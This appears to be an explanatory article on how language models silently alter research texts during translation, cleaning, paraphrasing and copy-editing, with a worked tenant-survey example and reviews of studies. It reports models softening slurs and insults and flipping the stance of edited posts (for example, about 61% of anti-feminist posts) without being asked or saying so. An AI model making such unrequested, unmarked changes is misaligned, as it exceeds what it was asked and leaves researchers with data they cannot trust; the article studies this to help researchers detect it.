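# Silent value-laden edits by language models in research texts

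## How language models came to process research texts

Silent value-laden edits are changes that a language model makes to a text without being asked and without marking them, on matters where people hold norms, such as politeness, political opinion or correct grammar. They concern researchers because many now use language models, programs that generate text, to prepare material for analysis. A model may translate survey answers, tidy interview transcripts or remove names from records. It returns a new text, in which an insult may be milder than the original or a speaker's dialect may have become standard grammar. A researcher who sees only the new version cannot notice these changes.

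### One answer on its way to a data table

Suppose a team of English-speaking sociologists surveys tenants in several European cities to find out how hostile they feel towards the officials who deal with them. One question is open-ended, and a tenant in Germany types, "Die vom Wohnungsamt sind alles Verbrecher, ham mir nie nix gesagt, und die Keller an Schalter 3 lacht dich noch aus!!" A close English translation is, "Them at the housing office are all crooks, never told me nothing, and that Keller at counter 3 laughs in your face!!" The tenant is invented, but the stages described below are ordinary practice.

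The source text is the tenant's German answer, exactly as typed. Translation comes first, so that the team can read every answer and apply the same scoring scheme to all of them. Cleaning then removes whatever interferes with reading or software, such as stray formatting, typos and the second exclamation mark. In an interview transcript, it would also remove timestamps and "um". Deciding whether "never told me nothing" is a slip or how this person talks takes judgement, and the cleaning instruction may well not cover it. Anonymisation replaces "Keller" and the counter number with placeholders to protect the tenant and the official.

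The result is the processed text, which would still be rude and ungrammatical if it were faithful. Finally, a person or a model reads it and scores its hostility from 0 to 4. The score, a 4, goes into the data table beside the tenant's age and city. The statistical analysis uses that column, and perhaps nobody on the team has ever read the German text.

*Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (Dzialets, Potriasaeva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 18,032 computer science learners from 173 countries, using a questionnaire offered in ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated all the open answers into English and then proposed topics for them, which two of the authors checked and extended by hand. The published dataset contains the resulting categories instead of the answers, because the participants had not consented to the release of individual responses. The paper describes the translation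 step without mentioning any check, and users of the dataset cannot check the translations themselves because neither the original answers nor the translations are included.

### Why researchers give these steps to a model

Before language models, research projects paid translators and had assistants go through transcripts line by line. Programs existed for translating text or finding names, but each did only one job. A general-purpose language model can do all of these jobs from written instructions. Researchers adopted these models quickly. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) searched leading journals from 2022 onwards for studies that used a prompted model to measure a social concept, and the earliest it found dated from 2023.

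Researchers usually turn to language models for speed and lower cost. Desai and colleagues describe the appeal of models as a "faster, cheaper" and possibly more accurate alternative to people at tedious work. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey* (2025), which tests several models on German open-ended survey answers, begins with the time and expertise needed to sort such answers by hand. Language is the other reason. In *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, Zaghouani (2026) points out that good human coding is scarce in many languages, which drives researchers to models but also leaves them without enough human codings to correct the models' mistakes. All three works are about labelling texts. The argument about language is even stronger for translation, because a team that cannot read Turkish can neither translate Turkish answers nor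 judge someone else's translation.

### How a language model produces a text

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of a model that, after "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The program selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same input can give different outputs.

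The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of existing text, mostly from the web. At each position, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this stage pre-training and the resulting model a base model.

A search-and-replace command that removes "Keller" leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. A language model given the same instruction rewrites the whole answer token by token, so "never told me nothing" survives only if the model selects those words again. It usually does, since the source text is in its input and models copy well. Common wordings still have an advantage, and Barolo lists a pull towards average output among the limits of the method.

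Models also make plain mistakes here. They can misread an idiom, drop a clause or add a detail that was not in the original, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance tends to fall in languages with little training text. These mistakes do not stem from a norm and need not push all the answers in the same direction, but they can damage a dataset as badly as value-laden edits can.

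### Preference tuning and the default tone

A base model continues text and does not follow instructions. Given "Translate this answer into English", it may continue with a second exercise, as if the line came from a schoolbook. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, needed about 13,000 of these examples, according to Barolo, while current systems often use millions.

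Preference tuning comes next, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as further training that rewards a model for output in line with human preferences. In the classic version, people rank several responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict a score for how much people would like a response. The developers then have the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier state. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. The rankings may come from another AI model instead of from people.

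Tuning changes the same parameters that the model later uses to translate a text or clean a transcript. If raters preferred courteous, well-organised responses in conversation, the model can become more likely to write that way in other tasks, including ones no rater saw.

Tuning has a large effect on free writing. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their tuned counterparts continue the openings of human texts in five genres, from news articles to fiction. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and removed base-model output that had degenerated into nonsense. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. In all five genres,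 the tuned models also shared fewer long word sequences with a large collection of pre-2023 text than the base models did. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that, of the models it compared with human writing, a base model came closest overall.

A detector responds to any regularity that separates machine text from human text, so these rates show that there is a recognisable default style but do not measure how polite it is. They also come from open-ended continuation. A model has far less freedom when it translates a given sentence, and only tests on edited texts can show how much of the style reaches them.

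Part of a model's tone is deliberate. OpenAI describes the default conversational style of its models as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Its *Model Spec* (2025), a set of written rules for model behaviour, includes defaults that users and developers can override. Other leanings are by-products. Barolo reports that preference tuning encourages agreeable answers and amplifies an existing liberal lean, and traces that lean to the raters' preferences and moral assumptions.

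Developers do not ask models to make unrequested edits, at least in their published guidance. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user who wants help with the flow of an essay. They write that this user probably does not want radical changes, and that substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. They also acknowledge that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour may not match what the document describes.

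### An instruction to leave the words alone

Researchers can also write their own instructions telling a language model not to change the wording of a text. Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) did so in *EuroSpeech* while building a corpus to train speech software. The corpus contains about 61,000 hours of recorded speech from 22 European parliaments, with each segment paired with its text. Some parliaments publish their transcripts as PDF files, which mix the speeches with speaker labels, timestamps and procedural notes. To clean these files, the team's software can optionally pass the text of each page to a language model, by default Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, which the team picked for its ratio of performance to cost. The model is instructed to return all of the spoken dialogue and nothing else, and the instruction ends with the words "do not alter the spoken text".

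In a test on one German session, cleaning lowered the median character error rate from 12.3% to 9.7%. This rate counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and divides them by the length of the text that serves as reference:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the number of characters in the reference. Pfisterer and colleagues compared stretches of the transcript with a speech-recognition program's output for the same few seconds of audio. The lower rate therefore means that the cleaned transcript is closer to that output, as expected once the labels and notes are gone. This is useful for matching text to sound, which was the purpose.

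The median is weak evidence that the model obeyed the last clause of its instruction. Official transcripts often differ from the spoken words before any model processes them, and the speech recogniser also makes mistakes. A median is also insensitive to rare events, so it would hardly have moved if the model had softened one insult in each of a dozen segments out of several hundred. Somebody would have to compare the speeches word by word, before and after cleaning, to find such changes.

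### What the score is meant to measure

The sociologists with the tenant survey want to measure hostility towards officials. Hostility is a construct, which means an abstract property that a study can't observe directly and has to infer from something observable, here the wording of an answer. Other constructs in survey research include trust and political ideology.

Measurement validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct. If the hostility scores rose with the length of an answer regardless of its tone, they would be a poor measure of hostility, even if the team assigned them consistently. Desai and colleagues discuss a similar case involving survey answers about neighbourhood safety. A respondent may dislike the neighbourhood without feeling unsafe in it, and a valid measure of perceived safety has to distinguish the two.

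Researchers often check validity against gold labels, which are human codings they trust enough to treat as the standard. Two trained coders might score 200 of the tenants' answers for hostility, settle their disagreements, and then compare their scores with the model's. Desai and colleagues recommend a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, because if 90% of tenants express no hostility, a program that always returns 0 would agree with the coders 90% of the time without measuring hostility.

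### Processing and annotation

Annotation turns text into a label or a score, as when a model reads the tenant's answer and returns a 4. Processing turns text into other text, and includes translation, cleaning, anonymisation and rewriting. Dzialets and colleagues used one model for both jobs in succession. After a bad annotation, another coder can score the same text again, but a bad processing step changes the text itself, and every later stage works from the changed version unless someone goes back to the source.

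Most methodological writing concerns annotation. Annotation accounts for 47 of the 50 measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, though they counted only tasks that yield a number or a category, which excludes translation. The methods literature that Zaghouani surveys also deals mainly with annotation: how models compare with crowdworkers, how prompt wording shifts the labels, and how to correct a statistical analysis for wrong labels. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a systematic review of language models in survey research, is broader and covers uses before, during and after data collection. Processing answers belongs to the last phase.

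Advice on annotation applies only partly to processing, because the usual safeguard is a set of gold labels, and their value depends on which text the coders read. Suppose a tenant called the housing office "crooks" and the English translation changed this to "unhelpful people". Coders who read only the English would give the answer a low score, and so would a model, so their agreement would not reveal the mistranslation.

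## What makes an edit silent and value-laden

Translating a tenant's "Verbrecher" as "unhelpful people" instead of "crooks", without saying so, is a silent, value-laden edit. "Value-laden" describes what changed in the answer, and "silent" means that nothing in the answer signals the change. An edit can be one without the other.

### Conditions for a silent edit

An edit is silent if the wording changed, nobody requested the change, and the output does not show it.

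After cleaning or anonymisation, a program can find changed wording by comparing the result with the original word by word. Translation replaces every word, so the comparison has to cover what the translation should preserve, such as who did what, how harshly the tenant puts it and how sure the tenant sounds. Making an insult milder, for example, counts as a change.

An edit counts as requested if the instruction states or plainly implies it. Somebody who asks for an English translation has also asked for English word order. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that transforms a text should change nothing the user or developer didn't ask it to change. In one example, a developer wants type labels added to a function that is meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug, because it starts from zero and so returns zero for any list of positive numbers. In OpenAI's model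 answer, the assistant adds the labels and leaves the bug in. A faithful transcript cleaner would likewise leave in a speaker's double negative.

Whether the output shows a change depends partly on the researcher's instructions. In a chat, OpenAI allows the model to point out that something in the text needs correcting. If the output is meant for a program, as when the developer writes "provide just the translation", the model should return the text without comment. Researchers with thousands of answers usually want this, since comments would clutter a data column. A model that follows the whole rule makes no changes, so it has none to report. But if a model softens an insult and still leaves out comments, the edit is silent partly because of the researcher's own instruction.

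The definition leaves out harm and intention. Deleting a doubled space without being asked is a silent edit too, and a harmless one.

### Content, origin and effect

Philosophers of science have long argued, often at cross purposes, about which scientific choices are value-laden. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes four meanings of the term, first set out in *On "Value-Laden" Science* (2021). Values such as health or fairness may justify a choice, motivate it, causally influence it, or be affected by it. In one of Ward's examples, a thrifty mother lists the ten cheapest dogs at an animal shelter, and her son picks the cutest from their photos. Her thrift causally influenced his choice but was not one of his motives.

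The dog example suits language models, because raters' liking for courtesy can shape a translation whether or not a model has motives. For edits, three senses are useful:

- An edit is value-laden by content if the feature it changes is evaluative, meaning that people hold norms about it.
- It is value-laden by origin if it comes from preferences that the model acquired in training.
- It is value-laden by effect if it favours one side, such as the officials over the tenants.

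Origin corresponds to Ward's causal meaning, and effect is close to the meaning that concerns affected goods. Content has no counterpart in Ward's scheme because it describes the text, not the choice. The invented edits below, whose causes are stipulated, show that an edit can be value-laden in one sense but not in another.

| Source text | Processed text | Cause | Content | Origin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
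| "My knee is buggered", in a regional language | "My knee is injured" | The model lacks the slang word | Yes | No | No |
| "The repairs start soon" | "The repairs begin soon" | Tuning made "begin" more probable | No | Yes | No |
| "I've waited since March" | "I've waited since May" | A slip | No | No | Yes, it flatters the office |
| "They are crooks" | "They are unhelpful people" | Tuning towards courtesy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

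A reader can judge an edit's content by comparing the two texts. Judging its effect requires some knowledge of the dispute and usually more than one answer, because a slip that makes the office look better in one answer may make it look worse in the next. The edit's origin is the hardest to establish. A model might render "Verbrecher" as "unhelpful people" because of its tuning or because it misjudged how strong the word is, and the result would look the same. Running the same answers through a base model and its tuned version could test this, but the base model may follow the instruction too poorly for a fair comparison.

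It is therefore best to define value-laden edits by their content, since this requires no guess about their causes. A count of such edits will then include plain mistakes that happen to change a rude or political word. Ward observes that people who disagree about whether an edit is value-laden may mean different things by the term. A developer who insists that a softened insult was only a translation error is denying that values caused the edit, which is compatible with a researcher's finding that the edit was value-laden by content.

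### Refusals, errors and requested changes

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing expressions from slang and other dictionaries, many of them slurs. They ran each sentence three times and gave no guidance on style. The model refused outright in only 232 of 70,041 cases, about 0.3%, but it softened much of the offensive language, in one example replacing a homophobic slur with "individual". A team can search the output for refusals and give those sentences to a person, but it can't find a replaced slur without checking the original text.

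Refusals should be rare when models edit research texts. OpenAI instructs its models to translate, paraphrase or correct sensitive text that a user supplies, even if they would not normally produce it. Some prohibitions remain, especially on sexual content involving minors.

Some responses combine a refusal with an edit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a roommate advert that excludes white people. In the recommended response, the assistant explains that it can't include the exclusion and then supplies an advert without it. This edit is value-laden but visible. It would have been silent if the assistant had supplied only the advert. Anthropic wants similar openness from Claude. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage that allows the model to decline part of a task without giving reasons, as long as it is open about not helping and doesn't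 pass off deliberately poorer work as its best.

Random errors have no consistent direction. If a model makes some insults milder and others harsher in roughly equal measure, the hostility scores become noisier but their average hardly changes. But an error can be systematic without reflecting a norm. A model that doesn't know a regional insult may weaken it in every answer where it occurs. A consistent direction is therefore not enough to show that an edit came from trained preferences.

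In biased labelling, the model leaves the text intact but gives it the wrong score. Ferrara and colleagues kept labelling separate from rewriting. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the paraphrases but deliberately did not use it to classify its own output. Instead, linguists and, separately, other programs classified how offensive the sentences were.

Detoxification systems rewrite rude text to make it polite while keeping its meaning. Their output may match a silent edit word for word, but with detoxification, somebody asked for the politeness.

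### Respondents who write with a model

A model may also have shaped an answer before the research team received it. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people on an online platform for recruiting research participants, and 34% reported having used language models to help them answer open-ended questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, the platform was Prolific, and 40% of the roughly 800 participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. Most of those who used models did so only sometimes, and their most common reason was help with expressing their thoughts. The 34% figure is at least two years old and comes from very experienced survey-takers, so it's a poor guide to surveys in general today.

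Zhang, Xu and Alvero also compared model-written text with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The model text was more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups in sensitive questions. According to Zulkey, the human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. This difference resembles the softening of a source text, although the study did not compare two versions of the same answer.

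Respondents who use a model can read the result and decide to submit it. Janet Xu, one of the study's authors, distinguishes people who use a model to sharpen a view they already hold from those who borrow its description of what others think. People in the first group may still endorse every word, while those in the second may have given the researcher an opinion that is not really their own. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) argues more broadly that such answers distort the concepts being measured and make respondents seem more consistent with one another than they are.

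Comparing the text before and after the team's own processing will not show whether respondents used a model, because the model's wording would already be in the earlier version. The evidence has to come from the answers themselves. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that existing detectors are meant for long texts, whereas survey answers are short and spread over several fields. It finds that AI use also shows in patterns across a respondent's full set of answers. In the Prolific sample, participants who were new to the platform, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using a model, so a difference in tone between such groups could partly reflect who used one.

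### Some hard cases

Suppose a team asks a model to correct the spelling in its transcripts, and the model replaces a slur with "person". This edit is silent, and it is value-laden because of the content it changes. Its effect is harder to state, because it makes the speaker look less hostile but also removes evidence of the insult for the people insulted. If the team had asked the model to remove all references to ethnic groups, it would have at least partly requested the slur's removal.

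Whether changing "ain't" to "isn't" is a silent edit depends on the instruction. "Ain't" is not a typo, so a request to fix typos doesn't cover the change. A request to correct the grammar arguably does, and then the edit is value-laden but not silent. The change may not matter much to a study of hostility, but it erases data that a study of dialect needs.

Some idioms have no equivalent in the target language. To mock petty bureaucracy, a German tenant might write "da wiehert der Amtsschimmel", literally "there neighs the office's white horse". "That's red tape" loses the mockery, and the literal version is baffling. Since any English version loses something, the loss counts as a silent edit only when a closer rendering was available, perhaps "typical pen-pushers", and the model produced a flatter one. Competent translators will disagree about some of these cases.

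Deleting an "um" is usually trivial, and many cleaning instructions include it. If nobody requested it, changing "I, um, trust them" to "I trust them" is a silent edit. The content is barely value-laden, since few people hold strong norms about an "um", but the edit could make the speaker's trust look firmer than it was.

Translating the German "Sachbearbeiterin" as "caseworker" loses the information that the caseworker is a woman, but the difference between the languages is enough to explain the loss. By contrast, when an edit changes "chairman" to "chairperson" in an English transcript, the speaker had both words available, people disagree about which is proper, and the edit replaces the speaker's usage with one side's. In a related example from OpenAI, a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure, and a reply that refers to the nurse as "her" counts as a violation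 because it makes an unnecessary assumption. Avoiding that assumption is sensible when the model is writing its own answer, but applying the same default to a text whose author specified a woman would remove information.

### Whether any rewriting is neutral

The hard cases suggest a general argument that no rewriting by a model is neutral:

1. Different wordings of the same content are not equivalent, since they vary in tone, emphasis or register.
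2. Rewriting therefore requires a choice that neither the source text nor the instruction fully settles.
3. The model's default, meaning whatever its training made probable, settles it.
4. Defaults embody norms.
5. So every rewriting brings norms into the text.

The tenant's "lacht dich noch aus" requires a choice because it can defensibly be translated as "laughs in your face", "laughs at you" or "makes fun of you", and these might not all get the same hostility score. Developers supply some of the evidence on defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and acknowledges that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgements. Askell and Carlsmith write that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour. OpenAI adds that training can teach behaviour it didn't intend,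 so a default may also reflect a norm that no developer chose.

Ward uses the term "inevitability arguments" for arguments that the evidence leaves a scientist's choice open, so values must fill the gap. A standard reply is that the scientist could flip a coin. Language models seem to do something similar, because the program that runs them usually selects tokens partly by chance. But the odds are unequal and come from training, and even a fair draw would require somebody to decide which wordings were acceptable. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that practical values also drive the decision to flip a coin. Ward replies that the answer depends on what "value-laden" means. A coin can keep values out of the scientist's motives for picking an option, but it can't remove the consequences of that option. Similarly, a milder word drawn at random still makes the tenant sound milder.

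The claim that every edit is value-laden is too strong. Removing a stray tab doesn't change the tone, and some default word choices reflect only how common a word is. Some tasks also don't force a choice. A translator must find new words, but a model cleaning a transcript can copy the old ones, so the argument is much stronger for translation than for cleaning. Even an edit that follows a norm may not favour anybody, as when a model replaces "start" with "begin".

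Human translators and editors also make choices. They soften insults, tidy grammar and have their own habits, so condemning models merely for having norms would mean condemning every translated survey too. But that doesn't make all choices equally good. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that science can give up the ideal of being value-free and still have ways to assess its objectivity. Anderson's criterion, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, is that value judgements guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. A model that removed every insult from the tenant survey would do this, because the results would show low hostility whatever the tenants had written.

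It is useful to compare a model's edits with the alternative, looking at which features change and by how much. A model that lowers the average hostility score by 0.3 points on the 0-to-4 scale does worse than a translator who lowers it by 0.1 and better than one who lowers it by 0.5. For a team that can't pay translators, the alternative may be to drop the Turkish answers, which would leave those tenants' hostility out of the results entirely.

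## Paraphrased and copy-edited text

Paraphrasing and copy-editing keep a text in its original language, so differences between languages cannot explain a change in tone or opinion. Researchers may paraphrase forum posts so that nobody can trace the person quoted through a search engine, or copy-edit clumsy answers before coders read them. A softened insult is harder to justify in a copy-edit, which should keep most of the original words, than in a paraphrase, which has to use new ones.

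### Slurs and insults in paraphrases

GPT-4o-mini rarely refused to paraphrase the sentences that Ferrara and colleagues gave it, but it softened many of them. The sentences came from a large corpus of web pages, and each contained one of 599 expressions, including racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic slurs. The prompt was only "Paraphrase the following sentence", followed by the sentence, and did not ask for milder wording.

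To measure the softening, Ferrara and colleagues recruited ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics. The sample contained 1,250 source sentences, each with one of its three paraphrases. Two linguists independently rated each sentence as formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) or taboo (4), without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. The final set covers 2,269 sentences.

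The average shift for source sentences at level c is

Δ(c) = Σ (p − c) / N

Here p is the level of a paraphrase, N is the number of paraphrases of sentences at level c, and the sum runs over these N paraphrases. If the paraphrases of four taboo sentences had levels 4, 2, 2 and 1, the shift would be (0 − 2 − 2 − 3) / 4 = −1.75.

| Level of source sentence | Average shift | Paraphrases that stayed at the same level |
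|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.7 | 15.6% |

About half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) became merely informal, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite. This pattern is especially damaging to a study of hostility, because the most hostile sentences change the most.

Ferrara and colleagues also had six small open models rate the same sentences. Ratings from all six fell for derogatory and taboo sentences, but the size of the fall varied widely, from 0.32 to 1.18 levels for derogatory sentences and from 0.60 to 2.33 for taboo ones. The best model agreed with the linguists on 52% of the sentences. Several tended to rate a paraphrase the same as its source, so a team that used one of them to look for softening could miss much of it.

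### How much of the fall is regression to the mean

A sentence rated taboo can only keep its rating or fall, because the scale stops at 4. Some of the fall would therefore appear even if GPT-4o-mini had returned every sentence unchanged. Suppose a linguist rates 100 derogatory sentences, giving each a 3 with a probability of 80%, a 2 with 10% and a 4 with 10%. About ten sentences will get a 4. If another linguist with the same habits rates those ten, the average will be about 3, one level lower, even though the sentences are the same. This is regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme measurement tend to look less extreme the next time because chance contributed to the first measurement.

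Chance also works in the other direction. The ten or so sentences that first got a 2 will rise to an average of about 3. If nothing but chance were at work, moves up and moves down between any two levels would be about equally common, and Bowker's test checks for this balance. It takes each pair of levels, compares the number of sentences that moved one way with the number that moved the other way, and adds up the results:

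χ² = Σ (n_ij − n_ji)² / (n_ij + n_ji)

Here n_ij is the number of sentences that went from level i to level j. If 40 sentences went from taboo to informal and 5 went from informal to taboo, that pair would contribute 35² / 45, or about 27. Four levels make six pairs, for which chance alone produces a total above 12.6 only one time in twenty. Ferrara and colleagues obtained 138.3, so regression to the mean cannot explain the whole pattern.

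The test does not show how much of the 1.7 levels is real. The average over all sentences would be a better guide, since chance rises and falls cancel out in it. Ferrara and colleagues give percentages within each level but not the number of sentences at each level, so a reader can't calculate that average exactly. But only formal sentences rose, by 0.16, while every other group fell by at least 0.38, so the overall average must have fallen unless more than 70% of the source sentences were formal or polite. That is very unlikely in a collection built around slurs and slang.

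So the softening is real, but the figure for taboo sentences probably overstates it. Two linguists rated each sentence, and using one linguist's ratings to select the taboo sentences and the other's to measure the levels before and after paraphrasing could correct this. The paper does not report this comparison or how closely the linguists agreed.

### Opinions in edited posts

GPT-4o-mini had no instruction about tone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) explicitly told nine models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Eight were open-weight, and the ninth was OpenAI's proprietary gpt-5.6-luna. In the task closest to copy-editing, the models improved old Twitter posts on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In a second task, they turned one-sentence arguments into posts on eight topics,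 such as gun control and the death penalty.

Tsirtsis and colleagues worded each request in three ways and collected five outputs per wording. For the first task, they asked the model to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. "More engaging" arguably invites a livelier statement of the opinion, so some changes in strength may have been requested, but the researchers never asked the model to change which side the post took.

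To score opinions, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of posts that people had labelled as in favour, and did the same for posts labelled as against. A post then gets a score between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), depending on which average it resembles more:

x = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

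Here, a is the post's similarity to the average post in favour, b is its similarity to the average post against, and T is a constant that sets how sharply the score changes with the difference between a and b. A post that resembles both averages equally scores 0.5. The final score combines results from five embedding models, weighting the more accurate ones more heavily.

The bias of a single edit is the score after editing minus the score before, y − x. Each post produced up to 15 outputs, and treating these as 15 independent pieces of evidence would make the results look more certain than they are. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that splits each difference into several parts:

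y − x = average bias + stance + post + wording + error

The stance term lets the bias differ for posts that were originally in favour. The post and wording terms account for effects specific to one post or one wording of the request. The remaining estimate is the average bias, with an uncertainty interval.

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, had an average bias clearly different from zero on all six Twitter topics. Its edits moved posts towards feminism, legal abortion, acknowledging climate change, Clinton and Trump, and away from atheism. The other models behaved similarly, except that a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias.

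This analysis leaves out edits that moved a post across the 0.5 line, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their views. But when researchers run thousands of answers through a model, the respondents never see the edited versions and can't reject them. These reversals are therefore the more important result for research. Tsirtsis and colleagues list them in an appendix, and the table gives four topics on which they were common.

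| Model | Feminism, against → in favour | Atheism, in favour → against | Gun control, against → in favour | Death penalty, in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 19% | 32% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 17% | 28% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 19% | 32% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 5% | 18% | 17% |
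| Qwen3 32B | 36% | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 4% | 37% | 13% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 19% | 2% | 21% | 11% |

The feminism and atheism columns come from improving posts, and the other two from turning arguments into posts. On these four topics, the rate of flips in the opposite direction was about 4% or less for every model. This imbalance would badly distort a survey. If 100 people wrote against feminism and 100 in favour, and Gemma 3 12B polished all the texts, about 61 of the texts against feminism and fewer than one of those in favour would switch sides.

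gpt-5.6-luna, the newest model in the test, changed sides less often than most of the others. When it improved posts, its highest rate after feminism was 15%, for posts sceptical of climate change, and it flipped only 2% of the posts against Clinton and 6% of those against abortion. On atheism, it did not share the usual direction, since slightly more of its flips went towards atheism (3.6%) than away from it (1.5%).

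### What the opinion score picks up

No person rated the edited posts, so all these figures depend on the classifiers. The combined classifier agreed with the human labels on 87% of the original Twitter posts, and on 82% of those about feminism, the topic with the most flips. Errors at that rate could produce a fair number of false flips, but they would have to run almost entirely in one direction to produce 61% one way and 0.4% the other. That could happen if polished prose, whatever its stance, resembled the average feminist post more than the average anti-feminist one. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the abortion classifier on a different kind of human text, and its accuracy held up at 83% to 84%. They did not test it on text written by models, and they acknowledge that human raters would be a valuable addition.

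Some of their examples are changes any reader would recognise. One person mocked a report about cracking summer ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version reported new research on thinning Arctic ice and ended with a hashtag for climate action. The model may have missed the sarcasm, in which case it simply misread a post that happened to be political. Another post, which called abortion murder, became praise for a strong woman, with a pro-choice hashtag.

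In other examples, the score changed although the writer's position did not, which raises doubts about what it measures. A Clinton supporter joked about getting too many campaign emails and promised to vote for her anyway. Qwen3 32B made the joke and the promise more exuberant, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Someone coding which candidate the writer supports would record no change. The writer of another post, classed as against atheism, was asked to become a vicar so often that they thought it might come true. The post's score fell from 0.23 to 0.06 after a model added a request for prayers. Part of the average bias therefore comes from greater enthusiasm or a stronger religious flavour.

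To check that the scoring method had not produced the biases, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that it held political views at one of seven points from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. More liberal instructions moved the edits further towards Clinton and away from Trump, while increasingly conservative instructions weakened and then reversed the bias in favour of abortion. The score therefore responds to political content, although it may not separate that content from tone.

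The shifts in the table do not all favour one political side. Edits also moved posts towards Trump and, in the second task, more often towards nuclear energy than away from it. Some of the shift in stance might be a by-product of the softening that Ferrara and colleagues measured. Posts against feminism often attack feminists and posts in favour of atheism often mock religion, so removing the attack may leave a text that sounds favourable to its former target. Human ratings of tone and stance for the same edited posts could test this.

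### Whether a model's own opinions leak into its edits

If a model edits posts towards what it would say itself, researchers could predict its editing bias by asking for its opinion. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues had five of the models write statements about each Twitter topic, starting with "I believe that", and scored them as they had scored the posts. Across the 30 combinations of model and topic, stated opinion correlated with editing bias at r = 0.41, which means it accounted for about 17% of the variation in bias.

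The 30 data points are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because the five models held similar opinions and had similar biases. The result therefore depends heavily on differences between just six topics. On one of these, atheism, the models wrote favourably when asked for a statement, yet their edits tended to move posts against it. Opinions carrying over into edits can't explain this, but it would make sense if the models were removing mockery of religion.

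Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, since a third factor could shape both the statements and the edits. For example, a model that tends to write positively about whatever a text mentions would make favourable statements about feminism and favourable edits to posts about it, without holding anything like an opinion. For a research team, a model's answers to a political questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to how it will edit respondents' texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tests that only measure stated opinions.

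### "Minimal" and "grammar" edits to student essays

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote short essays for or against self-driving cars. Each received comments from an expert and wrote a second draft. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to three models, gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike the other experiments, this one allows a comparison between what the models did and what each student did with the same comments.

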